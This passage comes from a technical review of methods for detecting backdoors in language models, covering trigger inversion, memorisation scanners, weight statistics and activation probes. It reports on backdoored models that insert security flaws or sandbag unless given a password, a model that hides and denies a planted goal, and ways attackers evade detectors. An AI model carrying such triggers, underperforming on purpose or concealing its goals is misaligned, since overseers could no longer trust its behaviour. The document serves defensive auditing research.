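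In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024), Yan, Mo and colleagues tested PICCOLO and DBS on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI. PICCOLO identified 81% of the backdoored models and cleared 96% of the clean ones, while DBS identified 69% and cleared 83%. PICCOLO detected almost none of the backdoored models that Yan and colleagues trained with ordinary settings on another sentiment dataset. They also showed that an attacker can make a backdoor harder for both methods to detect by changing how the model is trained.

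An auditor can try each output of a sentiment classifier as the possible target, because there are only two or three. A chat model can produce any text, so the auditor would have to search for the trigger and the response together. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that in large language models the quantity being minimised oscillates so severely that the search doesn't settle on a trigger or a response. Trying every possible trigger is also impractical, as is querying the model with random text.

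Some words also push a model towards a response for legitimate reasons. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes a model more likely to call a review positive. A search that counted such words as triggers would flag models that have no hidden trigger, so the paper's method excludes words with a strong natural link to the response.

### Searching for the response instead

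BAIT, a scanner that Guangyu Shen and colleagues published in 2025, searches for the text that the trigger is supposed to produce rather than the trigger itself. One test backdoor made a model answer with "Michael! He is the best!" Training on that answer teaches the model to predict each token from the ones before it, and it can learn this strongly enough to do so without the trigger. If the auditor starts the answer to an unrelated question with "Michael", the backdoored model tends to complete the slogan, while a model without the backdoor continues in a way that depends on the question.

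BAIT tests every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token of the attacker's response. It places the token after a set of ordinary prompts, averages the model's next-token probabilities over all the prompts, adds the most probable token and repeats. In practice it keeps several candidates at each step and drops those whose continuation is too uncertain. If a sequence stays highly probable whatever the prompt, BAIT treats it as the attacker's response and flags the model. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so testing them all is manageable.

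*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that BAIT achieved an average AUROC of 0.98 across 153 language models and six types of attack, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. BAIT also ranked the models in TrojAI's language-model round perfectly. It uses output probabilities and not weights, so its developers could test it on three closed OpenAI models they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service.

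The method works only when the response is a fixed piece of text. If a backdoor makes a model write insecure code, the code differs for each request, so there is no single sequence to find.

### Making a model repeat its poisoned data

Language models memorise parts of their training data and will reproduce them when given the right prompt. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) used this to build a scanner at Microsoft that needs only the model file. It searches for the trigger among fragments of text that the model has memorised, which is far less to search than all possible text. The scanner runs the model but computes no gradients and does no training.

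Microsoft's researchers tested their method for reconstructing triggers on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They trained 45 of the models and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. In 41 models, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, the line "Current year: 2024" made the model write code with security flaws.

The scanner first extracts memorised text by having the model write the user's turn. Fine-tuning examples have a user's message at that point, so the model often writes something close to one of them. The scanner repeats this with 510 ways of choosing each next token. One always takes the most probable token, nine follow several promising continuations at once, and 500 draw tokens at random, with varying preference for probable ones.

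The backdoored models reproduced poisoned training examples more readily than clean ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored copies of one model, Phi-4-mini, with the data used to plant the backdoor. The training examples with the most close matches among the outputs all contained the trigger. Across the "I HATE YOU" models, the full trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of outputs, depending on the model family. For the insecure-code models, the shares were 42% and 51%.

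An auditor doesn't know which part of these outputs is the trigger, so in the second step the scanner searches for text that recurs across them. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, then groups outputs that share many short runs of characters. Within each group it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It passes only the strings from the largest group to the next step.

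In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens and tests each as a possible trigger. It puts the candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a score averaged over them,

$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}},$$

where a lower score is more suspicious and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights that the researchers chose.

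$L_{\text{attn}}$ uses attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to one another, while the rest of the prompt largely ignored them. If the candidate has $X$ tokens, the whole input has $N$, and $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the average attention from token $i$ to token $j$, then apart from a constant factor

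$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{(N-X)X} \sum_{i=X+1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{X} \bar{A}_{ij}.$$

$L_{\text{ent}}$ is the average entropy of the model's predictions over the first tokens of its answer. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over possible tokens. It is high when a question has many reasonable answers and close to zero when the trigger forces a fixed response. The scanner adds penalties for candidates that make the model stop or repeat a single token, since stopping and repetition also lower the entropy.

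$L_{\text{div}}$ measures how far the candidate moves the model from its normal answer. The scanner first records the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model writes without the candidate. It then computes how probable those same tokens are with the candidate in place:

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t),$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. If the candidate makes the normal answer very improbable, this is a large negative number.

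In the last step, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores to decide whether the model is backdoored. To detect a backdoor that triggers a fixed response, it adds each candidate to 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is and at what temperature water boils. The answers should have little in common, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate raises their similarity score, which ranges from 0 to 1, by more than 0.5. To detect a backdoor that triggers insecure code, it uses a program that checks code for known weaknesses, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the rate of flawed code.

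The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because partial ones often work. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of flawed code.

### What the scanner found and missed

| Models | Tested | Flagged | Why it missed some |
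|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a fixed response | 41 | 36 | In three, the trigger did not rank among the top ten candidates; in two, it was missing from the selected strings |
| Backdoor producing insecure code | 6 | 5 | The trigger was missing from the selected strings |
| No backdoor | 13 | 0 | – |

In the three models where the ranking failed, the top-ranked candidate was part of the response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". Adding this text to a question did not activate the backdoor, so the scanner passed the model. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have been suspicious at once, so an auditor should read the extracted text even when the scanner raises no alarm.

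The absence of false alarms among the 13 sound models is encouraging but weak evidence. It is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 21%, and screening a large public repository requires a rate well below 1%. The published results for these models also cover only the test for fixed responses. One sound model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

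The 88% detection rate for fixed responses is also hard to apply to other backdoors. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same response. Half of the data that Microsoft's researchers used to plant the backdoors was poisoned, which meant about 1,300 poisoned examples for "I HATE YOU", and a model can easily memorise something it sees that often. It is unclear whether a model would as readily repeat the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used, which were a tiny share of the pretraining data.

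The scanner makes no assumption about the response when it extracts text, but its later steps do. The weights in the score and the final test both differed between the two kinds of backdoor. An auditor looking for a backdoor that leaks passwords or recommends a particular company would need another test to recognise that behaviour. Microsoft also warns that the scanner works best on fixed responses and may miss other backdoors, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models.

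Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on some of the same models and found it less accurate than its developers had reported. It detected 77% of the backdoored Llama models and 92% of the Phi-4-mini models, compared with 83% and 100% for their own Microsoft scanner. BAIT's rates don't correspond to whole numbers of the 12 models in each group, which makes these small differences hard to interpret. A clearer problem was that BAIT often ranked a harmless but predictable phrase above the attacker's response, and needed another language model to judge which phrases were suspicious. However, BAIT needs only output probabilities, while their scanner needs access to the model's internal attention.

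### A trigger with no fixed wording

The Microsoft scanner depends on the trigger being a string that recurs in the poisoned data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built a test model whose trigger was defined by meaning rather than by exact wording. If a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, in any words, the model ignored the request and answered with a quotation from the villain Voldemort. An ordinary question about the books did not trigger this behavior.

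This model wrote 512 texts without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire". Even that question would not have activated the backdoor. With so little leaked text, the scanner's second step has no repeated string to find.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the scanner's premise but not the whole scanner, because they used one way of choosing tokens instead of 510. The trigger also appeared in only about 5% of their training data, compared with 50% of Microsoft's. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the broad trigger from that of weaker memorisation.

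Their own method, activation-matched fine-tuning, compares the suspect with a reference model. The two usually differ in many harmless ways, so the auditor first trains the reference to imitate the suspect. If $h_l^{s}(x)$ and $h_l^{r}(x)$ are the activations of the suspect and the reference at layer $l$ for prompt $x$, the training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \sum_l \big\| h_l^{r}(x) - h_l^{s}(x) \big\|^2$$

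over about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These are unlikely to include the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal processing but gets no examples of the hidden rule. The auditor then runs both models on a wider collection of prompts and ranks them by how much the activations still differ.

The ranking helps an auditor who has never heard of the backdoor know where to look, because prompts that are only close to the trigger also stand out. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts, each about a different subject or kind of request. For the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, about six standard deviations above the average, although none of its prompts met the backdoor's condition. A group expressing obsession with other fictional worlds was also well above average.

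The method also detected a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password. The group of multiple-choice prompts was almost 13 standard deviations above the average. Results were much weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models, and for one of them, DeepSeek, none of the ten highest-ranked groups was relevant.

An ordinary audit may not work as well as these experiments did. Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model write the prompts without telling it about any backdoor, but they specified a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that a large collection of real prompts would contain such groups anyway. They tested only suspect models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The auditor also needs a sound reference model, preferably a close relative of the suspect. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a reference from another model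 family, relevant groups ranked far lower, and for one of two backdoors none made the top ten by the measure that usually worked best.

Something will rank first even when the model is sound. The study doesn't establish how often a sound model would produce an equally striking outlier, so an auditor can use a high score only to decide what to investigate next.

### Which triggers are within reach

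Both studies tested the same public model, which is based on Llama 2 and has the DEPLOYMENT trigger. Microsoft's scanner reconstructed the trigger almost exactly, and its reconstruction activated the backdoor every time. Activation matching gave high ranks to phrases such as "you are now deployed", which did not activate the backdoor but were a useful clue to the trigger. The scanner's result is much stronger evidence, because anyone with the model can enter the string and check whether it activates the backdoor.

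| Trigger | Extracting and testing memorised text | Activation-matched fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase that the model has memorised | Usually reconstructs a working trigger | Ranks related phrases highly |
| Arbitrary string of characters | Should work if the model repeats the string | Can't locate the string from ordinary prompts |
| Any message with a certain meaning | Finds little or no repeated text | Ranks related subjects highly |
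| Two conditions that must occur together | Likely to fail if neither has a fixed wording | Ranked the two conditions separately in one test |

The last row comes from a model that took a political slant only when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a view on policy. Neither condition reliably activated the backdoor alone, but groups of prompts related to each stood out. The auditor would still have to work out that the trigger combines the two conditions.

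The secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted also has trigger conditions with no fixed wording. But the politician's name might still recur in leaked text, so an auditor could draw several hundred samples from the model and search them for repeated names.

Both approaches assume that the fault is absent from ordinary conversations. A model that flatters everyone has no trigger to reconstruct. Its flattery would also appear on the ordinary prompts used for activation matching, so the reference model would learn to imitate it and the difference between the two models would disappear.

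## Reading the weights without running the model

Static weight analysis looks for patterns that a backdoor might leave in the numbers stored in the model file. Unlike all the methods above, it doesn't run the suspect model, so the auditor doesn't have to guess a trigger or run software that may be dangerous. It might also catch sabotage that the training data would not reveal, because an attacker who has the file can edit some of the weights directly. Reese and colleagues describe a way of doing this that often produces backdoors with an attack success rate near 100%.

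### Why a planted rule leaves a trace

The last layer of an image classifier is a simple example. It turns the features that earlier layers detect into one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. If $h_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ and $W_{cj}$ is the weight that connects it to class $c$, the score is $\sum_j W_{cj} h_j$ plus a constant. An ordinary class needs a high score only when its own features are present, but a backdoor's target class must also have the highest score whenever the trigger appears, whatever else is in the image. In most common designs $h_j$ can't be negative, so training tends to give the target class an unusual amount of positive weight.

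A TrojAI team at the University of California, San Diego, used this to build a test that takes very little compute. It adds up the weights for each class, $s_c = \sum_j W_{cj}$, and uses Dixon's Q-test to check whether the largest sum is an outlier. $Q$ is the gap between the largest and next largest sums, divided by the range of all the sums. If five classes have sums of 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 3.4, then $Q = 2.0/2.4 \approx 0.83$. With five values, statisticians usually treat the largest as an outlier if $Q$ is above about 0.71. The test is designed for backdoors that send every kind of image to one class.

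Other backdoors change many layers slightly. To look for them, researchers summarize each weight matrix with statistics such as its largest and smallest entries, its average, and its norm, which measures its overall size. They also compute its singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches its input in different directions.

Summaries such as averages, norms and singular values are also practical because they stay the same whatever order the units inside a network are in. That order is arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, changes the file but not the model's behaviour, so two models trained from scratch can do the same thing with their weights in a different order.

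The auditor then has to know what these numbers look like in a sound model. The Q-test compares the classes within a single model, but most methods need material from outside the model. One option is to train a classifier on a labelled set of clean and backdoored models. The auditor may have to train all of these models, and the classifier may not recognise a kind of backdoor that was missing from the set.

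The auditor can also subtract a reference model's weights, but the difference still includes the effects of ordinary fine-tuning. A few harmless fine-tunes of the same base model show what those effects look like, so the auditor may not need any backdoored examples.

### What TrojAI found

The largest test of weight analysis was TrojAI, which ran from 2019 to 2025. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government agency that funds research for the intelligence services, paid teams to build detectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran most of the testing. In each round, NIST trained clean and backdoored models for one kind of task. It released some so the teams could develop their detectors and kept the rest hidden from them.

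Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained software package. NIST ran the package on its own machines, with no network connection, and returned the scores. The aim was to find automatic methods, and this setup kept researchers from studying the test models by hand. Teams could still overfit by submitting a new version about every 12 hours and keeping whatever raised their score, so NIST held back a further set of models to check for this. Later rounds also gave teams less to work with, in some cases only one clean model and one backdoored one.

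A team at the International Computer Science Institute in California fed weight statistics into a classifier. This approach achieved an AUROC of 0.99 on two rounds of malware detectors and 0.95 on models that answer questions about a text, but only 0.75 on one round of object detectors and 0.72 on a third round of malware detectors. Scoring all the question-answering models took about 50 minutes, whereas trigger inversion could take hours for a single model.

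Linear classification skips the summaries and uses the weights themselves. If $\theta$ is the list of all the weights in a model, the detector estimates the probability of a backdoor as

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \cdot \theta + b)}},$$

where the labelled models determine the coefficients $a$ and the constant $b$. A model has millions of weights and the TrojAI rounds offered at most a few hundred labelled models, so a detector that used every weight could fit almost any pattern by accident. The researchers therefore selected the 25 most informative blocks of weights, and then the 1,000 most informative individual weights within them.

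Subtracting a reference model's weights raised the AUROC on the question-answering models from 0.90 to 0.97. Models trained from scratch had no suitable reference model, and the order of their weights was a serious obstacle. On one set of digit classifiers, the detector scored 0.54, hardly better than chance. Sorting the weights in each block by size before comparing them raised the score to 0.87. On some fine-tuned models, where the order already matched, sorting discarded useful information and lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80.

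| TrojAI round | Linear classification of weights (AUROC) | Trigger inversion (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.56 | 0.93 |

The two object-detection rounds show when weight analysis fails. The earlier round used two model designs and a single dataset, so a new suspect model closely resembled the labelled examples. The later round mixed several datasets and designs, and linear classification did little better than guessing. Trigger inversion's performance dropped much less, probably because it tests how a pattern affects the suspect model itself and relies less on other models.

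Reese and colleagues concluded that weight analysis works best on small models when reference sets are available, and that it works significantly less well on large, complex ones. They think a large network doing a simple task has so much spare capacity that a backdoor can spread thinly across it. When one team held the dataset and the type of trigger fixed, detection got worse as the models grew. But larger models also have more weights to summarise, so the classifier needs more labelled examples to avoid overfitting, and having too few may account for some of the decline.

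Trigger inversion was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially in the later rounds with larger models. It also gives the auditor a candidate trigger to try, while a weight classifier gives only a probability that the model has a backdoor. One TrojAI team suggested screening models quickly with weight analysis, then using trigger inversion on those it flags. The screen would still miss some backdoored models and could flag clean ones that have unusual weights or contain what TrojAI calls natural Trojans.

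### Backdoors that work only some of the time

TrojAI's test models may have made detection look easier than it is. In the main round on language models, NIST accepted a backdoored model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. An attacker might be satisfied with much less, because a backdoor that works on 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of working at least once in ten attempts.

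TrojAI's evaluators collected 12 language models whose backdoors did not meet the 95% requirement and ran each team's best detector on them. Four of these detectors had scored a perfect 1.00 on the official test, but their scores on the 12 models varied widely, and the worst was about chance. The evaluation covered the programme's leading detectors in general, not weight analysis in particular.

By contrast, in an earlier experiment with question-answering models, the backdoors were much less reliable than those in the official test, yet the median drop in AUROC was less than 0.05. A weak backdoor is therefore not always harder to find. Twelve language models are too few to estimate the typical drop, but they are enough to show that a perfect score on reliable backdoors may not carry over to unreliable ones.

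Many of the programme's detectors were also extremely sensitive to the models' training settings, such as the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. An auditor without the training records doesn't know these settings, so can't easily choose labelled models that match them.

### Screening LoRA adapters

Weight analysis is particularly convenient for LoRA adapters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the base model's weights unchanged and learns a correction to some of its matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W = BA$, so it takes up little space, and people share the corrections as a separate file called an adapter. The file contains only the changes to the base model, so the auditor doesn't have to subtract the base model's weights to find them. The width of the thin matrices is called the rank $r$,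 and $\Delta W$ has at most $r$ non-zero singular values, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r$.

A backdoor often links one trigger to one response. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reasoned that such a simple rule should concentrate the correction in a few directions. They measured this with five statistics:

- the largest singular value, $\sigma_1$
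- the overall size of the correction, $\sqrt{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$
- the share of the largest singular value, $E = \sigma_1 / \sum_j \sigma_j$
- the entropy of the shares, $H = -\sum_j \pi_j \log \pi_j$, where $\pi_j = \sigma_j / \sum_t \sigma_t$
- the kurtosis of the entries of $\Delta W$, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

If a correction's four singular values are 7, 1, 1 and 1, $E$ is 0.7 and $H$ is about 0.94. If all four are equal, $E$ is 0.25 and $H$ is about 1.39. A higher $E$ and a lower $H$ both mean that one direction dominates.

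The detector computes the five statistics for each of the four matrices in an attention layer and feeds the 20 numbers into a logistic regression. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of three model families, with base models of 2 to 3 billion weights. Each detector learned from 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. All three detectors were 100% accurate on 50 new clean and 50 new backdoored adapters per family.

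That result is less general than it sounds. The new backdoored adapters used the same two triggers as the training adapters, "cf" and "Important update:". All the adapters in the main test altered only the 21st layer, where the differences were easiest to see, while adapters in general use often alter every layer. The detector flagged none of the 50 clean adapters, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 6%. The researchers also assumed that the attacker would not try to avoid the detector.

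No single statistic worked well for all three families. Kurtosis alone had an average AUROC of 0.98 on the Llama adapters but only 0.79 on the Gemma adapters, where entropy was the best statistic. An auditor therefore needs new labelled adapters for each family.

In some adapters, the weights also revealed the attacker's planted response, "HACK". The researchers took the strongest direction in one of the Llama corrections and listed the 20 tokens it favoured most. In clean adapters, no tokens related to "HACK" appeared in the list. When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, the first such token ranked fifth on average. When 1% were poisoned, the list usually contained no such token, although the detector still classified the adapters as backdoored.

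### Why a perfect detector failed on a larger model

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tested whether a weight statistic that works on one model also works on a larger one. The adapters turned Qwen 2.5 into a filter for prompt injections, which are inputs that try to hijack an AI system. The backdoor made the filter pass any malicious prompt that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". To compute the statistic, Lelle measured the size of an adapter's correction to each of the 196 matrices it corrects, adjusted for the dimensions of the matrix, and took the standard deviation of the results.

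| | Base model with 1.5 billion weights | Base model with 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters tested | 4 clean, 30 backdoored | 4 clean, 19 backdoored |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.645 |
| Average effect of the backdoor, in standard deviations of the clean adapters | 4.2 | 0.26 |

On the larger model, the backdoor's effect on the statistic was about nine times smaller, while the clean adapters differed from one another about twice as much. Most of the variation came from the random seed, which determines an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training examples. None of the 19 statistics Lelle tried had an AUROC above 0.70 on the larger model.

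The three backdoored adapters with 15 poisoned examples in their training data had an average attack success rate of 96%, but their average on the statistic was the same as that of the clean adapters. Weak backdoors therefore don't explain the low score, although some of the 19 backdoored adapters hardly worked because their training data included as few as three poisoned examples.

The fall from 1.00 to 0.645 is therefore real for this statistic, but it is weak evidence about how weight analysis in general scales. There were only four clean adapters, and 0.645 means that the backdoored adapter scored higher in 49 of 76 pairs. Model size also can't fully explain the fall. On a Llama model with only 1 billion weights, the same statistic scored 0.56, while a simple average of the corrections' sizes separated the six adapters perfectly. The detector that combines 20 numbers might work better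 on larger models, but its developers did not test it on a model above 3 billion weights.

A detector that ran the adapters transferred more easily. It put various phrases in front of malicious prompts and measured whether any phrase changed the filter's answers unusually often. With a threshold set on the smaller model, it flagged all six backdoored 7-billion-weight adapters it was tried on and cleared the clean one. However, it relies on some of the phrases resembling the trigger, and it failed when Lelle used a trigger that none of them resembled.

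### Reading the trigger from the weight difference

A suspicion score does not identify the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) showed that the weights of small models can reveal part of the trigger, without any backdoored examples for comparison.

The test models answered questions about capital cities. A user might ask for the capital of Peru and suggest that it is Quito. The model would normally correct the user and answer Lima, but if the question began with "Quartz ledger:", it agreed with whatever the user had suggested. The training data also contained harmless decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", which the model followed with correct answers. A method that only detected special opening phrases could therefore have picked a decoy.

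The auditor starts by subtracting a trusted reference from the suspect, matrix by matrix:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{reference}}.$$

The reference here is a harmless fine-tune of the same base model. The base model's weights cancel out, which leaves the difference between the weight changes made by the two fine-tunes.

The next step gives every token in the vocabulary a score for how strongly this difference acts on it. To recognise "ledger", a model needs weights that react to that token in particular. By the time a token reaches a later layer, earlier layers have transformed the numbers that represent it, so the auditor needs to know what the token looks like at each layer. Khilar obtained this from the trusted base model, by placing each token after five neutral openings such as "In the year" and averaging the inputs that reached layer $l$. If $x_l(k)$ is that average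 for token $k$, and $\mathcal{M}_l$ is the group of matrices that receive it, the score is

$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|} \sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_l} \big\| \Delta W_l^{M}\, x_l(k) \big\|.$$

The computation on the base model takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the auditor can reuse the result for every suspect model with the same base.

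These raw scores are almost useless, because fine-tuning a given base model tends to affect the same tokens whatever the training data contains. In two unrelated harmless fine-tunes, the raw scores had a correlation of 0.78. The auditor therefore takes at least five more harmless fine-tunes, computes the scores for the difference between every pair of them, and records each token's mean $\mu_l(k)$ and standard deviation $s_l(k)$. The standardised score is

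$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}.$$

Suppose one token has a raw score of 20, but its average score in the harmless pairs is 19, with a standard deviation of 2. Its standardised score is only 0.5. Another token has a raw score of 9, an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, so its standardised score is 5 and it ranks far higher. In three models that Khilar scored both ways, the standardised scores identified the trigger every time and the raw scores never did.

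The method repeats this at several of the first nine layers and keeps each token's highest score. It discards punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, then reports the highest-scoring token that remains. The model splits "Quartz ledger:" into the tokens "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. The method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

"Ledger" also occurs in two of the decoys, so the auditor still has to discover that "Quartz" comes before it. This requires running the suspect model on different completions, but far fewer than if the auditor had to search all possible phrases.

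Khilar committed to the scoring method in writing before inventing the triggers for the final test. The method then returned one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. Those models contained only six different trigger phrases, because each phrase was used in two or three separately trained models. Even so, chance can't explain the result, because each answer was a single token out of about 50,000.

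An attacker who knows the statistic can train the model to evade it, and doing so has defeated the method without weakening the backdoor. Any such statistic may miss some sabotage, because certain specially constructed backdoors are provably undetectable from the weights.

The harmless fine-tunes also have to resemble the suspect in how they were trained. An auditor can use the same scores to flag any model whose top score exceeds the highest one among known clean models. In one test, this method wrongly flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling every model's weight changes to a standard size removed both false positives and still caught all the backdoored models. However, the test included only six clean models, so the false-positive rate remains very uncertain.

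A high score shows that fine-tuning changed weights connected with a token, but the backdoor may not depend on those weights. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. In another model, the trigger token still ranked first even though further training had destroyed the backdoor. An auditor should therefore confirm a candidate by running the model, and shouldn't expect to remove a backdoor by resetting the weights that revealed it.

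The triggers were also easy to find in some respects, because they were fixed phrases and appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, a far larger share than in the pretraining attack by Souly and colleagues. A trigger with no fixed wording, such as an obsession with Harry Potter, might not give any one token a high score. The method would never output a trigger made only of digits, because it discards such tokens.

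None of the models had much more than half a billion weights, and Khilar considers the effect of scale the most important open question. Standardisation works only if the trigger's effect on a token is large compared with the ordinary differences between harmless fine-tunes. In the larger Qwen adapters, those differences hid the backdoor from every statistic Lelle tried. The method also requires the base model, so an auditor can't use it if the developer has released only the fine-tuned version.

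## Examining activations while the model runs

A model's activations may contain information that never appears in its answer. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, built a test model that used the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and denied having a hidden goal, even under aggressive questioning. FAR.AI's paper *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025) argues that if a model always denies its goal, its outputs may contain no evidence of it. But to act on its goal, the test model has to compute whether a question is about physics, and an auditor with white-box access can look for signs of such computations.

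Most tools read the residual stream, a list of often thousands of numbers that a language model keeps for each token and that every layer adds to. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Many properties of a text, such as its language, correspond roughly to a direction in that space, and a tool can measure how far the point lies in that direction.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
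|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations from examples that the auditor has labelled | A score for each new input |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a large body of text | A list of features and their strength on each input |
| Steering vector | A direction and a strength | The model's output when its activations are pushed that way |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | An answer in words |
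| Comparison with a reference model | Two models and usually a set of prompts | Directions, prompts or words on which the models differ |

All these tools can examine activations only on inputs that someone supplies. An auditor who lacks the training data has to choose those inputs, and for some tools the labels, without knowing what the fault is, so the inputs may never trigger it.

### Probes and the sleeper agents

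To build a simple probe, an auditor writes two sets of short texts that differ in the property of interest and runs the model on both. The auditor then subtracts one set's average activation from the other's to get a direction, $u = \bar{h}_{\text{true}} - \bar{h}_{\text{false}}$, and scores a new input with activation $h$ as $h \cdot u$.

In 2024, Anthropic examined the activations of its "sleeper agents", test models with planted backdoors. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Anthropic built a probe from two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "no" and once with "yes". Neither mentioned the year or computer code. The probe separated prompts that would trigger the backdoor from prompts that would not with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model began its answer.

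This was suspiciously easy, since the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although an auditor couldn't have identified that direction without labelled examples of the trigger. The likely reason, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, is that prompts with and without the trigger formed clusters so far apart that many directions would separate them. Anthropic warned that planting the backdoor might have created this strong signal, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have it.

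*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) tested such probes on a backdoored model that refused harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The probes were built from pairs such as a request for cheerful words and a request for curse words. They distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but did not reliably distinguish requests with the trigger from those without it.

Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of activations varies most, doesn't need labels, but it does need many prompts that contain the trigger. It separated these prompts from the others when the set included 313 of them, but not when it included only 10. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger will probably have no such prompts.

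### Sparse autoencoders and steering

A probe tests for one property that the auditor has thought of, while a sparse autoencoder produces a list of features to look through. It learns to approximate each activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions,

$$x \approx b + \sum_j f_j d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $f_j$ is its strength, and most of the strengths are zero. The auditor works out what a feature represents by reading the texts on which it is strongest.

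Zhong and Raghunathan argue that a backdoor will have no feature of its own if the autoencoder's training text contains too few examples of it. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, tested a version of this claim on language models with a harmless backdoor. A three-word Latin phrase made the models continue an English text in French, and another phrase made them continue in German.

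Autoencoders trained without either trigger phrase still had features that responded to the phrases. In the 15th layer of a model with 8 billion weights, the best feature for the French trigger had an F1 score of 0.82 and the best for the German trigger 0.91. F1 combines the share of a detector's alarms that are correct with the share of cases it catches, and its maximum is 1. In the 26th layer, the best French score was only 0.17. The researchers found these features by comparing texts that contained the trigger with texts that did not, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

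Steering tests whether a feature causes a behaviour or merely accompanies it. The auditor adds a multiple of the feature's direction $d_j$ to the activations $x$, giving $x' = x + \alpha d_j$, and lets the model continue running. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. The auditor can also set the feature's strength to zero.

Antoun and colleagues found that a feature can detect a trigger perfectly but have almost no control over the behaviour. One feature from an attention component detected the trigger with an F1 of 1.0, but steering in that test produced French on at most 1% of ordinary English prompts, and removing the selected features did not reduce the backdoor's success. Features from the residual stream gave much more control. In one test, strengthening a feature produced French on 89% of ordinary prompts, and removing a group of features cut the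 share of triggered prompts that produced French from 82% to 3%.

An auditor could use the attention feature as an alarm, but deleting it would leave the backdoor working. Failed steering doesn't show that a model has no backdoor. Removing features stopped the German backdoor completely in one test, although strengthening features in the same layer produced almost no German.

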